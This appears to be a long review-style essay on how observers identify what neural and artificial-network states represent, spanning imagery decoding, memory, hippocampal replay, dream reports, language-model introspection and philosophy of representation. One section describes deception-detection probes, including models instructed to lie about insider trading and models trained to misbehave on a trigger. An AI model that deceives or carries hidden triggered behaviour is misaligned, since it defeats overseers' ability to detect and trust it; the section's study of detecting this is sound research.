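The researchers needed to know which cells receive light from which part of the scene, and to guess the circuit's task correctly. They found out what each simulated cell responds to by showing the network stimuli and recording its activity. They used the wiring instead of recordings from a live fly, but they still had to match internal states to input during active processing, which they did in a simulation.

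Wiring determines less of a network's activity when the network has many feedback loops. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested this on simulated networks whose true activity they knew. They gave a second network the same connections as the first but changed the properties of individual neurons. The connections often did little to determine the activity. Recordings from a small subset of neurons were enough to correct this, so even limited recordings of active processing can add a lot to a wiring diagram.

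Ding and colleagues (2025) analysed the MICrONS data from mouse cortex and found that neurons with similar visual responses were more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close together their fibres ran. An observer could use wiring to help group neurons with similar responses, but would still need a stimulus paired with a recorded response from each group to find out what the group responds to.

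### States that track neither end closely

Incoming and outgoing data work best for describing states near the edges of a system. In his network, Gamez described the neurons in Vision Input as "Red / blue visual input" and gave the wavelengths as 700 and 450 nanometres. For Motor Integration he entered "N/A" as the physical description, because describing the eye's movements in terms of physics would have been too complicated. He also points out that people have no everyday words for a state that responds to X-rays.

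The descriptions become less useful further in. Suppose a red cube is present half the time, a first neuron copies its presence correctly 90% of the time, and each later neuron copies the one before it with the same accuracy:

| Links from the input | Agreement with the input | Information shared with the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 3 | 76% | 0.20 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 bits |
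| 10 | 55% | 0.01 bits |

If the tenth link leads to the output, the middle neuron is five links from either end and shares only 0.08 bits with each. Gamez's cut-off of 0.1 bits would exclude it from both lists, even though everything that reaches the output passes through it.

A lower cut-off would catch this neuron, since 10,000 time steps are more than enough to detect 0.08 bits. But a match that weak leaves the label uncertain, because the neuron might mainly track something else that correlates with red cubes, such as how long the robot had been still.

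A missed link can also affect later tests. Gamez's visual test missed the effect of red input on Emotion, so it suggested that Emotion had no representational relationship with the sensorimotor layers. He therefore thought it was acceptable to limit the motor test to delays of up to 12 steps, which excluded any link to Emotion through those layers.

Gamez's definition allows a state to represent other internal states, which would cover the neuron in the middle of the chain, since it shares 0.53 bits with each of its neighbours. He left such states out of his catalogue because he found internal groups of neurons too hard to describe. For future work, he suggests repeating the analysis one level at a time. The observer would label the states nearest the input and output, inject noise into them, and see which deeper states respond.

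This would probably find more states, but their labels would become harder to interpret with every level, and a mistake near the edge would affect every later label. Theory can sometimes help instead. Shai and colleagues could describe states deep in their transformers because they had calculated an ideal predictor's belief state after each sequence of symbols. They calculated these belief states from the input, but they needed a theory to know what to calculate.

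### How much easier pairs make it

The best evidence on whether identification is easiest during active processing comes from trying it on the same system with and without matching inputs or outputs. Brain–computer interface research provides some of this evidence. Researchers train a decoder on an animal's neural activity and movements, but the recorded signals change over the following days and the decoder becomes less accurate. They can retrain it on new pairs of activity and movement, or they can adjust the new activity so that its overall distribution matches the old one, which doesn't require recording the new movements.

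*Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* reports that this adjustment made the old decoder significantly more accurate in monkeys. The adjusted decoder was still usually less accurate than one retrained on new pairs, especially after a long gap. One possible reason is that the monkeys had changed how they did the task. For example, a monkey can put its hand in the same place with its wrist at a different angle, which changes the muscle activity that the neurons help to produce.

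A method that also models how activity changes from moment to moment may do better. *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* reports accurate decoding over weeks to months without retraining on new pairs. Both methods start from a decoder trained on paired data, so they show how long old labels stay usable, but not how to work without labels.

Combining paired and unpaired data also works. *SOTAlign* (2026) describes a method for matching vision and language models that starts with 10,000 captioned pictures and adds up to a million unpaired pictures and texts. The method performed better when the unpaired data was more similar to the paired data (the correlation between performance and the distance between the two datasets was −0.76). This fits the robot example, where the structure ruled out most of the matchings and one or two pairs were enough to choose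 among the rest.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that identification is generally easiest during active processing, with exceptions such as the conditions in which Dyer and colleagues' method did better than an ordinary decoder. It doesn't support the stronger claim that states can be identified only during active processing, because an observer could do most of the identification from the ring in sleeping mice. Active processing doesn't guarantee identification either, because an observer with complete records of the input and output can still mislabel the frog's fly signal or miss a neuron in the middle of a long chain.

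Gamez's argument also treats active processing and paired data as if they always occurred together. Someone who steals a database of embeddings has the internal states a model produced while actively processing each text, but without the texts they face the hard version of the problem. Conversely, an experimenter who tells a person what to imagine can pair that description with the resulting brain activity, even though the imagined thing is absent.

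## States that are active when the stimulus is absent

To find out what someone is imagining, researchers usually train a decoder on brain activity recorded while the person looks at things, then apply it unchanged to activity recorded while the person imagines. *Multivariate cross-classification*, a review of this method, gives the example of Stokes and colleagues, who trained a classifier on brain scans of people looking at the letters X and O. They could then use it to tell which letter people were imagining.

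This works only if the brain uses the same code in both conditions. Suppose an observer records two neurons while a person looks at faces and houses. The decoder answers "face" if neuron 1 is more active and "house" if neuron 2 is. Here are the neurons' spikes per second above baseline:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Decoder's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a face | 10 | 2 | Face |
| Sees a house | 2 | 10 | House |
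| Imagines a face (same code, weaker) | 2 | 0.4 | Face |
| Imagines a house (same code, weaker) | 0.4 | 2 | House |
| Imagines a face (changed code) | 1 | 2 | House |
| Imagines a house (changed code) | 0.5 | 3 | House |

With the changed code, the decoder always outputs "house" and is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. The two imagined states are still easy to tell apart, because neuron 2 fires more than 2.5 spikes per second only for the house. The observer would need a decoder trained on imagination to detect this difference.

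Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, express the difference like this:

activity = A × f(s) + noise

Here s is the thing seen or imagined, f is the code that turns it into a pattern of activity, and A is the strength of the signal. When the stimulus goes away, A and the noise change, but f changes only if seeing and imagining use different codes. A decoder trained on seen things can then fail either because the code has changed or because noise drowns out a weak signal. If a second decoder, trained on imagined things, succeeds where the first fails, the code has probably changed.

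Reddy and colleagues made this comparison in 2010 with scans of people who saw or imagined objects from four categories, so chance accuracy was 25%. According to Zhang and colleagues, classifiers trained and tested on the same condition reached 67% for seen objects and 50% for imagined ones. Training on one condition and testing on the other gave 47% and 52%. Switching conditions therefore reduced accuracy by almost nothing beyond the effect of the weaker signal from imagined objects, which is good evidence for a shared code for these categories. But in the parts of the visual cortex laid out as a map of the visual field, only the classifier trained and tested on seen objects did better than chance.

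People with aphantasia, who can't form mental images voluntarily, provide evidence that the code can change when the stimulus is absent. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Chang and colleagues that used activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to decode what these people were trying to imagine. Decoders didn't transfer between perception and imagination in this group. Their accuracy was 26.2%, statistically no better than chance, compared with 43.9% in people with ordinary imagery.

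### Pictures reconstructed from imagination

In *NSD-Imagery*, Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues (2025) tested how well decoders trained on seen pictures work on imagined ones. The eight participants had already viewed thousands of photographs in an fMRI scanner. For the new session, each memorised what 18 letters stood for. Six stood for bars or crosses, six for complex pictures (five photographs and a painting), and six for words such as "banana" or "stripes". In the imagery trials, participants saw only a letter and had three seconds to imagine the item it stood for.

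The researchers took five existing decoders that turn brain activity into a picture, all trained only on seen photographs. They then asked 500 people online to judge the results. Each judge saw the original and two reconstructions, one of that original and one of another item of the same type, and chose the closer match. For the complex pictures, the judges chose correctly this often:

| Decoder | Seen | Imagined | Share of the above-chance score kept |
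|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye1 | 89.3% | 82.3% | 82% |
| Brain Diffuser | 88.5% | 82.7% | 85% |
| iCNN | 73.2% | 70.0% | 86% |
| MindEye2 | 90.6% | 64.8% | 37% |

The fifth decoder was at chance in both conditions. Much of the code for complex pictures does seem to carry over from seeing to imagining, since three of the other four decoders kept most of their accuracy. MindEye2 did best on seen pictures but worst of these four on imagined ones. With bars and crosses, its accuracy fell from 75.5% when they were seen to 50.2%, which is chance, when they were imagined.

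Kneeland and colleagues suspect that complicated decoders fit the details of visual responses too closely and fail when the signal is weaker. This could happen even if vision and imagination share a code, so the change in ranking isn't evidence that the code changes. But because the ranking changes, an observer can't choose a decoder for imagination by its score on vision. *MIRAGE* describes a decoder designed to transfer from vision to imagination. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it nearly matches the best score on seen pictures and loses only 5.9 points on imagined ones.

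Nobody can see the imagined picture, so the judges compared each reconstruction with the picture the participant had memorised. If a participant imagined a dog on the wrong side of the scene, a perfect decoder would score lower for showing it there. The words are even harder to score, because "banana" doesn't specify one picture.

Another problem is that the picture generators can produce a realistic photograph from almost no information. Researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions from randomised brain data by generating many pictures and picking the good ones. The judges' task guards against this, since both options came from the same decoder and looked equally realistic. But the pictures in the main figures of *NSD-Imagery* are the best of ten attempts, so they make the decoders look better than they typically are.

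The participants were also recalling pictures they had studied, which is easier to score than inventing something new. Zhang and colleagues found no study that had scored a reconstruction of an invented scene against a target picture. Some experiments also don't separate imagination from the lingering effects of seeing. In the largest public imagery dataset recorded with EEG (electrodes on the scalp), participants saw the target picture for four seconds immediately before each imagery period, so a decoder may only be detecting the remaining visual response.

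### Single neurons that respond to seen and imagined objects

Even a successful transfer between fMRI scans doesn't show that the same neurons are involved. In *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) point out that seeing and imagining could use separate circuits in the same patch of cortex, and that these circuits would look alike in a scan.

*A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, by Wadia and colleagues (2026), provides some of the first evidence from individual neurons. They recorded 714 neurons in 16 epilepsy patients, in the ventral temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. First they worked out the code for seen objects. They passed the pictures through an artificial network trained to recognise objects, and reduced its activations to a list of 50 numbers for each picture. For most of the neurons that responded to pictures,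 the response depended on these numbers in a simple way:

response = b + k × (a · x)

Here x is the list for the picture, a is the neuron's preferred direction among such lists, b is its baseline, and k is the slope of its firing rate along that direction. For example, suppose each list has two numbers, and a neuron has a preferred direction of (0.6, 0.8), a baseline of 5 and a slope of 3. A picture of a bird at (2, 1) scores 2.0 along the preferred direction, so the neuron fires 11 spikes per second. A picture of a saxophone at (−1, 2) scores 1.0, so the neuron fires 8 spikes per second.

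Six of the patients then imagined some of the objects they had seen. Wadia and colleagues recorded 107 neurons with this kind of tuning during the imagery task. Of these, 43 became active again, and their responses followed the same preferred directions as during viewing. The researchers could reconstruct the imagined objects from this activity. A description based on the objects' visual features also fitted the responses better than one based on meaning. This rules out the simplest alternative, that the neurons responded only to the idea of a bird and not to how it looks.

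When patients imagined something they had seen, only about 40% of the tuned neurons detectably reactivated, and other neurons were active only during imagery. A decoder could also easily distinguish seeing from imagining. Wadia's claim in Caltech's *Imagine That* that imagining something puts the visual system back into the state it was in when the person first saw it is therefore too strong. Fleming and Dijkstra think the true overlap is probably larger than 40%, since noisy recordings would hide some of it.

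A partial overlap can reduce accuracy substantially. Suppose a decoder adds up the responses of 107 equally informative neurons and tells two seen objects apart 98% of the time. If only 40% of the neurons carry the signal during imagery but all of them stay as noisy as before, accuracy falls to about 79%.

### Remembered positions

*Perception and memory have distinct spatial tuning properties in human visual cortex* (Favila, Kuhl and Winawer, 2022) measured how the code changes. Nine people learned to associate each of four coloured dots with its own pattern, shown at a different position around the centre of the screen. In the scanner, they either saw a dot with its pattern or saw only the dot and recalled the pattern.

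The researchers knew from a separate session which part of the visual field each point in the visual cortex responds to. This let them plot the response as a hill around the pattern's position and compare the hill's height, width and peak location between seen and remembered patterns. The peak was at the pattern's position in both conditions. The average height was a 0.92% change in the fMRI signal for seen patterns and 0.26% for remembered ones, as expected if memory is a weaker copy of vision.

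In V1, the hill was 38° of the circle wide for seen patterns and 131° wide for remembered ones. Scaling the whole hill down wouldn't change its width, so that alone doesn't explain the difference. Some points far from the pattern's position responded more strongly during memory than during vision. In later visual areas, the widths were about the same in both conditions.

Noise could make a response look wider, so Favila and colleagues added noise to the data for seen patterns until they were as noisy as the memory data. None of the simulations produced a V1 response as wide as the one measured during memory. With eight times less signal relative to noise, only 10% did. They also simulated people forgetting patterns, mixing them up or misremembering their positions, but matching the measured width required far more errors than well-trained participants would plausibly make.

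The likely explanation is that recall reverses the usual flow of visual signals. They normally travel from V1 to later areas, where each neuron covers a larger part of the visual field. When they travel back during recall, the fine detail that the later areas never kept can't be restored. A model of the visual system reproduced the main pattern when the researchers reversed its flow of signals.

The effect on a decoder depends on what it has to distinguish. A decoder trained on seen patterns could tell which of the four positions someone remembers, because the positions are 90° apart and the peaks are accurate. But if it estimated a pattern's size from the width of the V1 response, it would mistake a small remembered pattern for a large one. Other features also differ in how well they transfer. For example, *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal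 cortex* reports a closer match between seeing and imagining for an object's meaning than for its real-world size.

Memory activity is sometimes in a different place from the perceptual response. According to *Scene Perception–Memory Pairing Extends to the Superior Parietal Cortex*, seeing scenes and remembering places activate separate parts of the superior parietal cortex. Looking for memories only where the perceptual response is strongest would therefore miss much of the activity.

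### Memories that seem to leave no activity

In working memory, people hold something in mind for a few seconds after seeing it. *Representational formats of human memory traces* (Heinen, Bierbrauer and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that the memory's representation shifts from visual details towards meaning within this short period. A decoder trained on visual details could therefore fail even if the person still remembers what they saw.

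An item that someone has temporarily set aside is especially hard to detect. Psychologists study such items by showing people several things to remember, then a cue that indicates which one will matter. LaRocque, Lewis-Peacock and Postle (2014), in *Multiple neural states of representation in short-term memory*, describe evidence that people take about a second to set the others aside. The others aren't forgotten, since people are still slower to reject one that appears as a wrong answer in the test five seconds after the cue.

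In 2017, Wolff and colleagues used EEG to look for remembered items that people were not currently using. Participants memorised two tilted gratings and knew which one they would need first, so they could set the other aside. During the wait, the researchers could not decode the tilt of the grating that had been set aside. They then flashed a bright, neutral shape, the same on every trial, and could decode that tilt from the brain's response. In another experiment, a cue told participants that they would never need one of the gratings, and the researchers could not decode its tilt from the response to the flash.

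Wolff and colleagues trained the decoder on responses to the flash, so their method didn't require that seeing and remembering share a code. They labeled the responses from their record of what they had shown a few seconds earlier.

They interpreted the result as "activity-silent" memory. On this view, seeing the grating temporarily changes the strength of the connections between neurons, so the neurons don't have to keep firing to preserve the memory. The flash reveals the memory by sending activity through the altered connections, much as a sonar pulse reveals an object that makes no sound.

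Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte disputed this in 2021 after reanalysing the data. They could decode the set-aside items before the flash when they used a more powerful analysis, or when they used the strength of the alpha rhythm (about ten cycles per second) instead of the raw voltage. They concluded that these memories had been active all along and that the first analysis had lacked the statistical power to detect them.

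Suppose the EEG signals for two remembered tilts differ by only 0.3 standard deviations of the noise. A decoder will then identify the remembered tilt correctly about 56% of the time. It needs 59 correct answers in 100 trials to beat chance at the 5% level, so the observer will usually miss the memory. If the flash halves the noise, accuracy rises to about 62% and the observer will usually detect the memory. The flash will seem to have brought back a silent memory, when it only reduced the noise around a signal that was already there.

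The reanalysis undermines the best-known evidence for silent storage but doesn't show that silent storage never happens. A weak active signal and altered connections could also coexist. Anyone who claims that a memory is silent should at least report the smallest signal their analysis could have detected.

### Replay during sleep

In a rat's hippocampus, many neurons fire only when the animal is in a particular place. During sleep and rest, these neurons sometimes fire in brief bursts, in the same order as they did while the rat was running along a track, but much faster. Researchers call this replay. To identify it, they record how strongly each neuron fires at each position during the run, then apply a decoder to short windows of sleep:

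P(x | n) ∝ P(x) × Π fᵢ(x)^nᵢ × e^(−τ × Σ fᵢ(x))

Here fᵢ(x) is neuron i's firing rate at position x, nᵢ is the number of spikes it fires in the window, and τ is the window's length. The decoder multiplies over all the neurons to get the probability of each position. Suppose neuron A fires 20 times a second at the left end of a track and twice a second at the right end, and neuron B does the reverse. If A fires one spike in a window and B fires none, the decoder gives the left end a probability of 91%.

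The decoder always assigns the probability to positions on the track, even if the spike had nothing to do with the track, because it has no option for "none of these". Researchers therefore look for several consecutive time windows whose decoded positions move steadily along the track.

Chance can produce such sequences too. If five neurons with different preferred positions fire once each in a random order, that order will match their order along the track, forward or backward, 1 time in 60. About 83 of 5,000 such bursts would therefore look like perfect replay. Researchers estimate the chance rate by shuffling the data, but some shuffles underestimate it, as happened with the neurons that seemed to follow the price of Bitcoin.

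Researchers can film an awake rat, but they can't observe what a sleeping rat's neurons are replaying. *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, by Takigawa and colleagues, addresses this problem using rats that ran on two tracks. The researchers detected replay of a track from the order in which neurons fired. Separately, they ignored the order and checked whether the neurons that fired were those more active on that track than on the other. Both tests should point to the same track for a real replay, but they should often disagree about sequences that arose by chance. Researchers can use this agreement to compare detection methods, but not to confirm that any single event is a replay. The tests are also not fully independent, since both rely on the same recordings of the rats running.

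In 2009, Girardeau and colleagues used stimulation to interrupt the bursts of activity that often accompany replay in sleeping rats. These rats learned a spatial task more slowly than rats that received the same stimulation at other times, so the bursts matter for later behaviour. The result doesn't identify what any burst represented, because the stimulation interrupted all of them regardless of content.

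### Dreams and the value of a report

People can describe their dreams, so researchers can check a decoder against those descriptions. Horikawa and colleagues (2013) scanned three people as they fell asleep, woke them repeatedly and asked what they had been seeing. They collected about 200 reports with visual content from each person and grouped the words into categories such as "building" or "car". They then trained decoders on scans of the same people looking at photographs from those categories while awake.

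The researchers applied the decoders to the last few seconds before each awakening. When choosing between a category the person had mentioned and one they hadn't, the decoders were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The effect is modest, but it shows that seeing and dreaming share part of a neural code. The dreams came from the start of sleep, so the result may not apply to the longer dreams of REM sleep.

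Dream reports can be wrong because people forget dreams quickly, may lack words for what they saw, and may fill in gaps without noticing. Such inventions can be convincing. In a 2005 study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

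Wrong reports also change a decoder's apparent accuracy. If the decoder has to choose between two categories, and its errors are unrelated to the person's, then:

measured accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

Here a is the decoder's true accuracy and r is the accuracy of the reports. If one report in five were wrong, a measured 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 67%. The formula doesn't work if the decoder and the person make the same mistakes. For example, if a dream was about a boat but the person's brain activity and report both shifted towards "car" as they woke, the decoder's wrong answer would be counted as correct.

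A report can also be good evidence about what a person experiences but poor evidence about what their visual cortex distinguishes. People with aphantasia say that they have no mental image, and there is no reason to doubt them, but researchers can use activity in V1 to decode what they are trying to imagine.

### Concepts that a language model does not write down

A language model may also have a concept active that appears in neither the prompt nor the text it is writing. The Texas features behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer "Austin" are one example. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found another when the model wrote rhyming poems. Before it started a line, features for words that could end the line, such as "rabbit", were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with a different rhyming word. The planned word is absent only briefly, because it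 usually appears at the end of the line and confirms the features' label.

Lindsey tested a case where the text never confirms it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in 2025. He asked Claude models to write a particular sentence and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", as they wrote it. To find the pattern for "aquariums", he had recorded the activations when a prompt asked about aquariums and subtracted the average for other words. This is the same method as training on seen pictures and testing on imagined ones. He then compared the pattern v with the activations h while the model wrote the sentence:

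similarity = (h · v) / ( |h| × |v| )

A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity was higher for the word in the instruction than for unrelated words, although the model wrote the sentence as requested. It was also higher, though by less, when Lindsey told the model not to think about the word. In the most capable models he tested, the signal faded before the last layer, which would explain why it didn't affect the text.

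The word is present in this experiment, because the instruction contains it and the model can attend to it at every step. But this is equally true when the instruction is not to think about the word, so the word's presence can't explain why the similarity was higher for one instruction than for the other.

The same paper tests reports against a known answer, which nobody can do with dreams. Lindsey added the pattern for a concept directly to the model's activations, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings. It reported no injected thoughts in the 100 trials without one. For these models, a correct report was therefore fairly strong evidence that the concept was active, but the lack of a report was very weak evidence that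 it wasn't. An injected pattern may be easier or harder to notice than one that arises naturally, so these figures may not apply to ordinary use.

### Why deception detectors lack reliable labels

To train or test a probe that detects when a language model is deceiving someone, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive and examples they know to be honest. A model deceives someone if it tries to make them believe something the model represents as false. The prompt and answer aren't enough to determine what the model represents or what it is trying to achieve.

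If a model writes that an unsafe bridge is safe, it may be lying, but it may also be mistaken, playing a character or repeating a document it has no reason to doubt. Even a true answer can be deceptive if the model chose it to mislead. So an observer with a complete record of the text still has to guess whether to label it deceptive.

A common solution is to tell the model to lie. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instructed a version of Llama 3.3 to be honest or dishonest about simple facts, and trained a linear probe on its activations. They then tested the probe on more realistic scenarios, such as one where the model conceals insider trading. When they set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses triggered a false alarm, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the responses they had classified as deceptive.

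The scores are impressive, but the instruction to lie is part of the input, so a probe trained this way may track the instruction, or the feeling of a made-up scenario, rather than the deception. The realistic tests make this less likely, though in those tests the researchers had to judge from the text which responses were deceptive. Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar problem in probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. Some failed when the statements contained "not", so those probes can't have been tracking truth in general.

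In 2025, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued that this lack of reliable examples is a basic obstacle to evaluating deception detectors. Asking the model doesn't help much because the observer can't trust a deceptive model's report, whereas a dreamer has little reason to mislead the researcher.

The problem is worse when deception is rare. If 1 in 1,000 responses is deceptive, a probe that detects 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones out of every 100,000. Someone then has to decide which of the 1,094 are deceptive, still without labels.

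Researchers can get better labels by training a model to deceive under known conditions. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested probes on models they had trained to behave normally until the prompt contained a trigger. The trigger told them when each model was about to misbehave, and simple probes could detect this almost perfectly. However, they warned that the training might have made the state unusually easy to find. A model that learned to deceive without anyone intending it might represent its deception differently, and researchers would have no trigger to check the probe's results against.

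## Whether a state that tracks its input counts as a representation

The switch inside a refrigerator door tracks whether the door is open. An observer could discover this by opening and closing the door once, and the match would be perfect. But few people would say that the switch represents the door. This suggests an objection to Gamez's claim. The states that are easiest to identify during active processing may be the ones that are least clearly representations.

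Gamez could accept the switch as a case of representation, since his definition already includes a stone. But under a stricter definition, a long list of states that match the input might contain few or no representations.

### Carrying information, making it usable and using it

Baker and colleagues sort definitions of representation into three senses. In the information sense, a state represents whatever it carries information about. In the usable sense, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that the rest of the system could use. In the used sense, the state must affect later processing or behaviour.

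The signals leaving the retina contain the information a person needs to recognise an object, but a simple decoder can't extract it. Later visual areas can't add to this information about the object, but they can put it into a form that is easier to use. Even information that is easy to decode may be irrelevant to a task. For example, the texture of a maze's walls may be easy to decode from a rat's brain, but it doesn't help the rat find its way to food unless the rat can climb the walls.

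The evidence from earlier experiments supports different senses:

| Evidence | Sense of "represents" |
|---|---|
| Tuning curves, spike-triggered averages, encoding models, mutual information with the stimulus | Carries information |
| Linear probes and other simple decoders | Carries it in usable form |
| Choice probability, intersection information | Suggests use, but doesn't establish it |
| Stimulating area MT, editing the Othello network's board, replacing Texas features with California ones | Is used |

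Matching states to input therefore supports only the weakest sense of "representation", or the middle one if the decoder is simple and the feature matters to the system. But the interventions in the last row also took place during active processing, since the monkeys were watching dots when the current changed their judgements and the language model was answering a question. So active processing also makes it easier to test whether a system uses a state.

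Baker and colleagues don't rank the senses, because each suits different research. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can't yet use it to understand anyone, but the memory may help when they learn the language. Under the used sense, that memory wouldn't count as a representation until then, which is a disadvantage for a researcher studying learning.

### Relays and recruited states

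The philosopher William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that a state can respond to a stimulus and affect behaviour without representing anything. Anyone who calls a state a representation has to show that it does the job of representing rather than a simpler one. He calls this the job description challenge.

Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, explains that Ramsey's target is the "receptor notion", on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Scientists can use this notion to justify saying that cells in the visual cortex represent edges. It would equally justify saying that the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap represents the prey. Ramsey thinks that such states are better described as "reliable causal mediators or perhaps relay switches", in a passage quoted by Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009), in *Where is Cognitive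 Science Heading?*

One way to apply the challenge is to explain the behaviour without the word "represents" and see whether anything is missing. Opening the refrigerator door closes a circuit, and the light comes on. Saying that the switch represents the door adds nothing to this explanation. The same seems true of a robot's neuron that fires when the camera detects red and makes the eye turn. Ramsey does accept some representations, including internal models that, like maps, match the structure of what they model.

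Fred Dretske had already proposed an answer in the 1980s. He agreed that a state can indicate something without representing it. In his account, a state represents something if learning recruited it to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Suppose a neuron fires whenever a tone sounds, and food always follows the tone. Learning strengthens the neuron's connection to the movements that take the animal to the food because the neuron fires when the tone sounds. This gives the neuron the function of indicating the tone. If the same connection had formed by accident, the neuron would have the same effects but wouldn't represent anything.

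An observer could not tell these two neurons apart using only recordings of the finished system. They would need to know how the connection formed, which is hard to find out in an animal. With an artificial network, the observer can save copies of the weights during training and check when the connection appeared and whether it reduced the network's errors.

Ramsey isn't persuaded that the history makes the difference. The refrigerator's manufacturer also chose the switch because its position depends on the door. In Ramsey's view, having "the function of causing something to happen in certain conditions" doesn't by itself make something a representation. Dretske could answer that the switch has its function only because of a person's plans, whereas the neuron got its function from the animal's own learning. An artificial network fits neither case exactly, since it learns its own connections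 but a person chooses what it should learn.

Another reply keeps the receptor notion but restricts where it applies. *Representation Re-construed* proposes that scientists ascribe natural representations only to systems they regard as organisms. That would exclude the refrigerator, but it would also make the status of the robot's neurons depend on whether the observer chooses to regard the robot as an organism, which isn't something the observer can measure.

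### Standing in for something absent

John Haugeland argued in 1991 that for an internal state to represent something is for it to stand in for that thing when a system's senses no longer register it. Someone planning a route can think about a street they can't see, but a relay does nothing until something triggers it. Andy Clark and Rick Grush made a related proposal in 1999. One of their examples was a circuit that predicts the feedback from a moving arm before the real signals arrive, so the brain can correct the movement sooner.

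A strict version of this view would exclude any state that is active only while its stimulus is present. The states Gamez found easiest to identify would then not count as representations, and the offline states he found difficult to identify would be the clearest examples.

A milder version requires only that a state be able to work without its stimulus. Piccinini includes this capacity in his definition of a structural representation. Signals from the target must be able to activate the state, and the state must also be able to guide behaviour when those signals aren't activating it. A neuron that responds to a red cube could then count as representing it even while the cube is in view.

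An observer can partly test whether a state counts as a representation by labelling it while the stimulus is present, then checking whether the state becomes active again when the stimulus is absent. Some neurons became active again when patients imagined objects they had seen, though the experiment didn't show whether those neurons guided behaviour.

Working neuroscientists seem to have something like the milder version in mind. In *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) asked researchers who had published studies on place cells and on decoding fMRI patterns how they would define representation, and 102 replied. He drew up a list of conditions from their answers and the literature. One condition is that a pattern of neural activity can play its representational role even when the thing it represents is absent.

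Even this capacity may be too easy to satisfy. Morgan argues that structural representations, like receptors, occur in systems without minds, such as plants. A plant's internal clock, for example, keeps tracking the time of day in constant darkness. He concludes that explaining offline thought will take a richer notion than either receptors or structural representations. Ward (2026) also requires independence on the output side, so a state that directs behaviour must be separable from any particular behaviour to count as a representation. A neuron that could only trigger one eye movement would fail this test.

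### Measuring what the sensors don't show

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, turned Haugeland's idea into a number:

R = I(E;M|S) = H(M|S) − H(M|E,S)

Here E is the state of the environment, M is the system's internal state and S is its current sensor readings. H is uncertainty in bits, as before. R is therefore the information that the internal state adds about the environment for an observer who already knows the sensor readings.

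If an internal state only copies the input, the sensor readings determine it completely. H(M|S) is then zero, and so is R, however well the state correlates with the input. Marstaller and colleagues give the example of a digital camera, which stores a detailed picture but holds only information from the light that reached its chip.

Suppose the robot looks at a cube that is equally likely to be red or blue. The cube stays in view for two frames, and then a screen hides it. One neuron copies the colour in the current frame, and another holds the colour from the frame before. In the second visible frame and the first hidden one, the results in bits are:

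| | Visible: shared with the colour | Visible: R | Hidden: shared with the colour | Hidden: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the current frame | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds the last frame | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

While the cube is visible, both neurons match its colour perfectly and both have an R of zero, because the camera already supplies the colour. We can distinguish the neuron that remembers the colour from the one that copies it only by hiding the cube. This is a serious problem for identifying representations, in this sense, by matching them with the input during active processing.

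Sensors rarely capture everything about a stimulus, even when it is present. A single frame doesn't show which way an object is moving, for instance, so a memory of the last frame can add information while the object is still in view. To measure this added information, the observer needs a record of the environment separate from the camera's data. Such a record is easy to get in a simulated world like the one Gamez's robot occupied.

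Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on simulated agents that had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, one at a time, for 20 steps. Each agent moved sideways along the bottom and had four upward-facing sensors with a gap in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identified the size of the block, so an agent had to compare readings from different moments to succeed.

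The researchers evolved two types of 16-unit controller, an artificial neural network and what they called a Markov brain, which was built from logic gates. They ran 200 evolutionary experiments with each type, each lasting 10,000 generations. In 18 of the Markov brain experiments, the controllers evolved to handle all 80 starting positions correctly. The best neural networks handled 77.

R and performance both rose over the generations in both types of controller, but this is weak evidence of a link because it could be a nonsense correlation. A comparison of the 200 finished experiments is more informative. Markov brains with a higher R tended to perform better (a rank correlation of 0.55), but there was no reliable relationship among the neural networks (−0.10). The researchers suggest that the neural networks had more difficulty forming memories.

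In both types of controller, the internal states held more information about the environment two steps earlier than about the present environment, again beyond what the current sensor readings provided. The Markov brains' movements also came to depend less on the sensor readings from one step before. Both results are consistent with the agents using memory, though neither shows which internal states they used.

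R has limits as a test of the decoupling view. It measures only information about the actual environment, so it excludes imagined scenes, which are among the clearest cases of thinking about something absent. R also depends on which features of the environment the observer records. Marstaller and colleagues chose four, including the block's size and direction, and acknowledge that the choice reflects their own view of what matters.

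### Whether a state can be wrong

*Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) describes one of the few points on which philosophers of representation agree, which is that a representation must be able to misrepresent. A map can show a street in the wrong place, whereas tree rings carry information about a tree's age but can't misrepresent it.

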